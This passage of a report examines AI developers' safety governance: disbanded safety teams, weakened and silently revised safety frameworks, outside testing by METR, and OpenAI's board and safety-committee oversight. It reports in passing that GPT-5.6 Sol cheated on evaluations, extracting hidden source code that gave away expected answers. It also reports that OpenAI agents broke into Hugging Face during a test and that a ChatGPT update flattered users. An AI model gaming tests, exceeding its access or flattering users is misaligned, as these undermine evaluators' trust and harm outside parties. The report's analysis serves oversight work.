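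Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive the previous November and had not returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after that, though another said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The refusals may therefore have reflected a power struggle as much as OpenAI's view of the research.

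OpenAI has since disbanded other groups, including its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Moving researchers to other teams does not necessarily reduce safety work, and people inside a product team may catch problems sooner. But a separate team has a budget and a leader who can complain in public, as Leike did.

### The departures from xAI

Two of xAI's founders announced within about a day of each other in February 2026 that they were leaving. One was Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of the 12 founders had now left, along with at least six other researchers in a few weeks. The reasons for most of the departures are unclear. Ba thanked Musk and said he would remain "a friend of the team". Musk said that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". In March he wrote that xAI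 "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Fortune, 2026).

Two former employees gave The Verge a harsher explanation in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One, who had left earlier that year, said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said that xAI had let its safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters for material such as child abuse images. He added that staff made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said that engineers put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time nobody reviewed them. He believed Musk wanted a more "unhinged" model because Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship.

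Both men spoke anonymously, and their accounts of the team's removal and Musk's motives are allegations. The second man's claim that xAI had "zero safety whatsoever" is too strong if the first is right that some filters remained. But the new organisation chart that Musk shared shows no safety team. According to the Washington Post's sources, xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so the change may have been smaller than it sounds.

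Devin Kim, an engineer suing xAI, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present to its leaders on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

### Musk's reply

Musk responded to The Verge's report by saying that safety is everyone's job at xAI and that separate safety departments have no real power. He compared xAI with Tesla and SpaceX, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026).

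A safety team may have little power over company decisions. OpenAI's superalignment team had a famous leader and a public promise, yet managers refused its requests for chips. OpenAI employees warned that a ChatGPT update flattered people, but the company released it anyway. Meta's child safety staff objected to romantic chatbots but were overruled. A company can use such a team to reassure the public while ignoring its advice, and outsiders may take longer to notice the problem than if the team didn't exist.

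Making safety everyone's job can also work, but only if ordinary engineers have the time to check their changes and the authority to stop a release. The Verge's sources said engineers at the company had neither, and one said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Engineers who want to delay a feature have to say so in a group chat, in front of Musk and all their colleagues.

Some of the work also needs specialists. A good software engineer can't judge whether an answer about growing a virus would help a terrorist. Someone also has to maintain the test questions, run them on each new model and compare the results. xAI seems to have accepted this at least in part, since it advertised new safety jobs after the scandal over photographs altered to undress people.

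The comparison with Tesla and SpaceX leaves out government regulation. American carmakers must meet federal crash standards, and rocket companies need a licence to launch, however they organise their staff. xAI needs no comparable licence to release a new version of Grok. Because it faces fewer outside checks, it has a greater need for employees whose job is to raise objections.

If the problem with safety teams is that they lack power, Musk could have given xAI's safety team the right to delay a release. He was freer to do so than almost any other chief executive in the industry.

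### What headcount and test length can show

Headcounts are easy to misread because companies define safety work differently. One may count the engineers who maintain its filters, while another counts only the researchers who study catastrophic risks. A cut from 60 people to 50 may matter little, but a cut from three to none is more serious because some work has probably stopped. Even a large team is weak evidence of safety if managers can ignore it. Resignations are no better as evidence. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that the senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026 had varied reasons.

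Test length has similar limits. Three days are too few for a trial with human volunteers, but a year of testing would reveal little if the tests were too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer measure how capable it was. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether the model could automate research, according to METR's review of the company's February 2026 risk report.

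METR (2026) ran into a different problem in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it left those attempts out. METR considered none of these figures robust, and repeating the same tasks for another month would not have settled which one to believe.

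It is more useful to know whether the developer tested the version it released, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether a bad result could have delayed the launch. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o allowed for such a delay despite the short schedule. METR has cautioned, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough "by itself" to manage the risks.

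### Testing in late 2026

Outside testers now get better access at some companies than they did in 2024. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and another version it called "railfree", and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. It also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR said the approval requirement had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR has continued this kind of work with Anthropic, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

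Outsiders have also begun to examine companies' internal use of AI agents, which testing before public release can come too late to cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early 2026 pilot assessment of the risk from this use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. METR ran a second exercise from August to October.

In July the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for assessing risks, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. It ranked OpenAI first in this area for its broad tests and its work with outside testers, a better result than the reports of 2024 and 2025 might have suggested. But it urged OpenAI to assess the dangers of using a model internally before giving most staff access to it.

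The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. This does not prove that xAI had none, because the company had not answered the institute's survey and the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. xAI could easily correct the impression by saying who tests Grok and whether those people can stop a release.

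## Weakened written safety commitments

In its safety framework, a developer promises what it will do if a model's test results are bad. Such a promise matters most when keeping it would prevent a launch, but the company can rewrite it at any time. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each weakened a promise in their frameworks. OpenAI mentioned its change in a numbered list, Anthropic defended its change at length, and xAI published no explanation.

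### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stronger safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability. One such level was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use weapons such as biological ones. A model at that level needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3, meant to protect against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

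Anthropic also promised what it would do if a model needed those safeguards before they were ready:

- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance.
- If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete its weights if it could not secure them.
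- It would not train an equally or more capable model until the security safeguards were in place, and would pause training if necessary.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, so after that its promise to pause mattered mainly for future models. The company had left the safeguards for those models largely undefined.

Anthropic dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, it recommends that developers of AI that could dramatically speed up research make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include detailed logs of its development work and research into better security, but they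 do not guarantee that the model will be safe enough.

Some promises remain in an appendix, where they depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
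| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

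"Highly capable" means the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. None of the three situations covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, although such a race is likely and is where the old promise would have mattered most. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether any of the three situations applies.

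### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress in Washington. Third, a single company might be unable to build the protections future models would need. It cited RAND, an American research organisation, which had described its own highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

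The third reason explains why Anthropic could not promise to build those protections, but not why it could not promise to stop if it lacked them, since a company can always stop. The real obstacle is competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. That may well be right, but Anthropic gave up the promise before facing that situation, which it concedes in the policy "has not yet arisen".

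Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. It says it rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that kind of weakening much harder to spot, so the company deserves some credit for making the change openly.

GovAI pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite also did not lower any safeguard already in use. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and took on new duties. It must publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, and get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight body must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also publishes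 a roadmap of safety goals, though it describes these as "not hard commitments".

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. "Broke" is too strong, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments. The critics' argument about the promise's value is stronger, because people relied on the promise expecting it to hold under competitive pressure, and Anthropic withdrew it because of that pressure.

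### What OpenAI and xAI changed

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute preprint that compares successive versions of developers' frameworks, reports that OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones.

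OpenAI disclosed this change in item 11 of a 12-item changelog, but Zhu found two other weakened commitments that the changelog left out. OpenAI had previously promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth, but the new version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Under a new footnote, most models derived from a model below the High level are also exempt from additional safety measures. This is sensible for compressed copies, which are usually no more capable than the original, but riskier for fine-tuned models, because further training can add abilities.

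In August 2025, six weeks after releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, xAI replaced its commitment to have outsiders red-team its safeguards (attack them to find weaknesses). Zhu classed the change as a weakening because it affected who would do the testing. Two days later, xAI replaced the file with another that had the same date. The new file no longer listed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, among the organisations credited with helping to identify topics for xAI's bioweapons filter. Zhu did not count this as a change to a commitment.

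xAI weakened another promise in June 2026. It had undertaken to keep its models' dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. It replaced this limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, with a margin of security. Although 50% was a very generous limit, outsiders could at least check whether a model met it.

### Measuring unannounced changes

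Zhu collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, so Zhu could trace 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, in wording that ranges from "must" to "may".

The coding, or classification, has four steps:

1. Find each old commitment's counterpart in the new version, and look for new commitments that have no predecessor.
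2. Label the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or non-binding section, or added.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result.
4. Compare each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The change is *announced* if a reader of that account would learn of it and its direction, *partly announced* if the account identifies only the commitment or its general type, and *silent* if the account does not mention it even in general terms.

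Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and it now promises one at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft described this as "adjusting the update cadence", so readers could learn that the interval had changed but not that it had become longer.

Zhu calculates two versions of the silent revision rate:

Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

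Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's version 3.0 contains 86 material changes. The company announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The rate of unannounced changes is (31 + 27) ÷ 86, or 0.67, under a strict count that includes the partly announced changes, and 27 ÷ 86, or 0.31, under a lenient count that excludes them.

Anthropic announced some of the changes, including the end of its promise to pause. It only partly announced others, including the removal of a rule that it would fully test any model substantially more capable than the last one it had fully tested. In its post, Anthropic gave the new schedule for risk reports but did not mention that it had dropped this rule.

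Anthropic had promised to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the only ability on it was carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic silently dropped the list in Version 3.0, whose table of dangerous abilities has no separate entry for cyberattacks. The change looks more important in hindsight because, six months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

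### What the count found

The table gives Zhu's figures for most of the revisions. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
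| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

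Developers published some account of eight of the 12 revisions. Across those eight, 64% of material changes were silent by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions, which contained 88 material changes, and published no account of them, so Zhu could not calculate a rate.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% were weakenings. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those count as improvements, weakenings make up about 48% of the total. The 75% also includes 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, which Zhu counts as weakenings. Without them, the share is 70%.

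By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers therefore left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but they described the weakenings more vaguely. For instance, Google DeepMind used to define one threshold partly as AI progress speeding up substantially ("e.g. 2x") from its 2020 to 2024 rate. It removed the number and the dates, and told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions.

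Meta, by contrast, stated plainly in its changelog that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which is a serious weakening. Meta had been less open in March 2025, when it replaced version 1.1 with an altered text under the same version number. The altered text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available.

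A redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked, prevents most of these problems. According to Zhu's list, Anthropic published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Anthropic's website links to redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Zhu found that the redline from 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly state two of them. But a redline marks a changed comma the same way as a deleted promise, so readers have to work out which edits matter.

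Readers also need the earlier texts to check whether a changelog is complete. Anthropic has published a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document that describes how the company meets legal requirements, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu held the hypothesis being tested, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. All the other coders were versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model, so no second person coded the texts independently.

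Using Claude to label the changes creates an obvious conflict of interest, because 165 of the 392 changes behind the pooled rates come from two revisions by Anthropic, its maker. In Zhu's counts, the lenient rate is 24% for Anthropic and 35% for the other developers combined. Anthropic's lower rate may be deserved, since it writes longer explanations than most, but Claude may also have been biased toward its maker's explanations. Only independent human coders could settle the matter, and Zhu has released the texts, labels and instructions that other researchers need to recode the changes.

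The coders also disagreed about what counts as partly announced. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's labels of announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion is 0.667. But they agreed with Zhu in 94% of cases on whether a change was completely silent.

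Rechecking the labels reduced the share of changes that developers left out altogether (the lenient rate) from 53% to 30%, but the share they failed to state clearly (the strict rate) fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that developers fail to state most changes clearly is therefore fairly solid, while the 30% estimate depends much more on the coder's judgement.

The rates also treat every change equally, so holding a meeting less often counts as much as abandoning a promise to delete a dangerous model's weights. A developer could therefore have a low rate and still hide its most important change. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries, whose rates might be just as bad.

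Omitting a change from a changelog also doesn't prove that the developer meant to hide it. The writer may describe the changes the company set out to make and overlook smaller ones. Zhu thinks this explains why changelogs omit changes in general, but not why developers describe weakened safeguards more vaguely than new ones. That difference could also be unintentional, because a writer who is proud of a new safeguard may spend more time describing it.

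### Adaptation or weakening

Some safety commitments ought to change. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. It explained in its changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. Readers who disagree with the decision can still see what changed and why.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, based largely on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They also compared versions of the frameworks and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They argue that when developers don't explain such changes, outsiders can't easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment.

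One example is Google DeepMind's deletion of the figure "2x" from the wording of a threshold for its models. The company may have found the figure impossible to measure, or it may have wanted more freedom to decide that a model had not crossed the threshold, and the new wording is consistent with either explanation.

If a developer stated a limit on acceptable risk, readers could see when it raised that limit. But every developer scored below 25% on setting one. Most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, so a company can accept more risk without editing its framework, and counting edits cannot detect this kind of reduction.

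An explanation can also leave readers with the wrong impression. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", with temporary measures if necessary. Zhu classes this as a silent weakening. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That statement is defensible, because the temporary measures had to give the same assurance as the full safeguards. But the changelog did not mention that Anthropic had replaced its general promise to pause.

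### Clauses that depend on rivals

In less than a year, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Version 2.0 had no such provision.

These clauses are based on the idea of marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds when others already exist. If a would-be terrorist can already get help from a competitor's unprotected model, a second unprotected model adds less danger than the first did, and strict filters on it may mostly inconvenience honest users.

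This argument works only if the two models are about equally capable and equally easy to use. If the second one gives better answers or has ten times as many users, removing its filters could add a great deal of risk. The company making the comparison also benefits from concluding that its safeguards make no difference.

The larger problem arises when every developer cites the others in this way. Each may be right that its own decision adds little risk, but together these decisions remove most of the protection. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards over time.

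Anthropic guards against this better than a simple matching clause would. If it relies on a marginal risk argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. It has also promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar. But it does not have to stop while it catches up, unless one of the other two situations in its appendix applies.

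### Links to owners and competition

The changes themselves are documented, since anyone with both versions of a framework can compare them. The reasons are harder to establish.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. No published evidence shows that an investor asked for the change. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them. If Anthropic followed the same procedure for version 3.0 itself, the chief executive, a founder with a large stake in the company, helped to propose it.

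The new policy took effect on the day of Defense Secretary Hegseth's ultimatum over military uses of Claude, but this is probably a coincidence. The policy covers catastrophic risks rather than terms for military customers, and Anthropic refused the ultimatum. A rewrite this long must also have been under way for some time.

OpenAI's framework explicitly mentions competition in one clause, so the link between competition and that clause is documented. Its reasons for dropping the promise of access for outside researchers have to be inferred. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with its rivals, but they were talking about how much time it gave testers.

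xAI's motives are the least clear. Former employees have described Musk as hostile to safety restrictions, but no published evidence connects him to the framework's wording. The changes of June 2026 may also have had a duller cause. The new text refers to "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act, so lawyers may have rewritten the section to fit European rules. Microsoft gave legal obligations as the reason for its less frequent reviews.

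### Revisions since September 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, dated July 8, 2026, appears to be the latest version of the policy, and it keeps the appendix on competitors. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on October 29, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The change did not affect what the company has promised to do about a dangerous test result.

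In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra on September 1 and does not appear to have published a replacement by late November.

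OpenAI says its practices have become stricter in the meantime. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it says the new requirements slow its releases. It also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders can't tell which of these practices it has committed to keeping, or whether it will still be able to adjust its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones.

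## Boards, trusts and committees meant to hold owners back

A developer can rewrite its own safety promises, so their strength depends on whether anyone can refuse the people in charge. OpenAI gave the power to refuse to a nonprofit board, and Anthropic gave part of it to a trust. At xAI and Meta, the chief executive also controls the shareholder votes, so nobody inside the company can refuse him for long. OpenAI's arrangements have faced the most conflicts, which show more about how those arrangements work than the company's charter does.

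### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a for-profit business to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. On paper, few companies had a stronger check on their investors. The directors chose their own successors, and no investor could vote them out, not even Microsoft, which has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019.

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Six months later Helen Toner, one of the four, gave fuller reasons on a podcast, and Fortune (2024) summarised her remarks. She said that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without warning the board, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's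 formal safety processes. She also said that after she co-published a paper that was more favourable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Other people support some of this account. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with it, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is hardly neutral, but Toner has no such tie and described the same event. Ilya Sutskever, who also voted for the dismissal, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About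 ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The dismissal lasted only days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who left with him. Hundreds of employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter demanding Altman's return, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Altman came back, and OpenAI replaced most of the directors who had voted against him.

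Microsoft, a large investor, had no vote on the dismissal but could influence the outcome because it was offering the researchers jobs. The board had the legal power to remove a chief executive but no way to keep the researchers. If the directors had held out, much of the staff might have moved to Microsoft, where a nonprofit board would have had no authority over their work.

The directors also handled Altman's dismissal badly, giving the public almost no explanation. Mira Murati, whom they made interim chief executive, had shared concerns about him with them, yet she wanted him to stay and pressed them to justify the dismissal more fully. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Employees may have signed the letter for several reasons, including loyalty and the value of their shares, but the board might have kept more of them if it had set out its evidence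 on the first day.

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, later wrote that "self-governance mechanisms like those employed by OpenAI will not suffice", as quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. They were on the losing side of a dispute that was more about trust in Altman than about any single safeguard. The dispute is still the clearest case of investors and staff together defeating a body that was supposed to be independent of them.

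### The safety board shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Former insiders have described three occasions when someone bypassed the board or misreported its decisions.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he quit in April 2024, said some colleagues believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft never got the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. His account appeared in a New York Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*.

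Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the company had bypassed the safety board. He said the tests in India had used no OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Microsoft then reversed its denial, according to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, bypassed a safety board that the two companies ran together.

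Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, raised the same incident when she testified in 2026. She said the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her view is probably right. The early Bing chatbot was rude and odd but not dangerous, and skipping a review still matters because the next model released that way might be dangerous.

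The second occasion came that same winter, when Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. The summary also reports that Altman did not tell the directors about the Indian test. The New Yorker describes what seems to be the same episode. In its version, Toner asked for the paperwork and found no approval for the most controversial features, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

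Tech Brew reported that much of The New Yorker's evidence consists of memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei. Both men had fallen out with Altman, and Amodei now competes with him as head of Anthropic. This is a reason to treat their opinions of Altman with caution, but a weaker reason to doubt their accounts of whether an approval existed.

Murati described a third occasion under oath. She said Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Her answer doesn't establish that Altman knew the statement was false, because he could have misunderstood the lawyers. Murati now runs a rival company too, though she had supported Altman's return in 2023.

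In each account, the safety board was weak because it relied on others to bring models to it and to report its decisions accurately, so it could not block a launch it had not heard about. Toner's remedy was simply to ask for the documents, but few directors would think to ask unless they already suspected something.

### What two attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI planned to restructure so that its nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities, and both pressed the company to change the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In October 2025 both officials let a revised plan go ahead, under which the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit.

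Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions. The main ones bearing on safeguards are:

- Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
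- A committee of the nonprofit's board, the Safety and Security Committee, can demand extra protections or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

The second condition is unusually strict, because directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation can defend almost any reasonable balance between its purpose and shareholders' returns. At OpenAI, a director who votes to shorten a safety test because investors want an earlier launch violates the company's charter, though outsiders couldn't identify the violation without knowing the reason for the vote.

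The fourth condition addresses Toner's complaint about inaccurate information. If Kolter can read the board papers and listen to the discussion, he doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's summary, though he still depends on what managers put in those papers.

OpenAI can undo some of these protections, but it must notify California first. The nonprofit controls the company through special shares, which its board can decide to give up. It must tell the state's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study the plan at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also give notice before it materially changes the safety committee's authority. A duty to give notice is weaker than a veto, but the California and Delaware attorneys general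 both reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. Within a year of the restructuring, two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, had to be off the company's board, but all the others could serve on both. A director might approve a launch for the company and then be asked to overrule it for the nonprofit. California's response is to have these directors trained each year on their separate duties, which seems a modest precaution.

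The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, was a little more positive and saw some good in the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases.

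Hedley's view fits the documents better. The committee now has an explicit power over releases, which is more precise and much less disruptive than the power to dismiss a chief executive. But Weissman's point about practice remains valid, since OpenAI has not announced any case in which the committee stopped a launch that management wanted. If the committee blocked an important model and senior researchers threatened to leave for a competitor, its members would still face the same choice that the old board faced in 2023.

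The Safety Advisory Group, which sits below the committee, reviews test results but can only make recommendations. OpenAI's framework states that "OpenAI Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". Such an exception is sensible for emergencies, since a company may need to fix a dangerous fault overnight, but this sentence is not limited to them. Anyone checking a particular release therefore has to find out whether the group took part. The nonprofit's board can reverse leadership's decision if it learns of the decision in time.

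### What Musk v. OpenAI settled

Much of the sworn testimony about these episodes exists because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. Musk, a cofounder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, claimed that they had turned a charity into a moneymaking business. He sought $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

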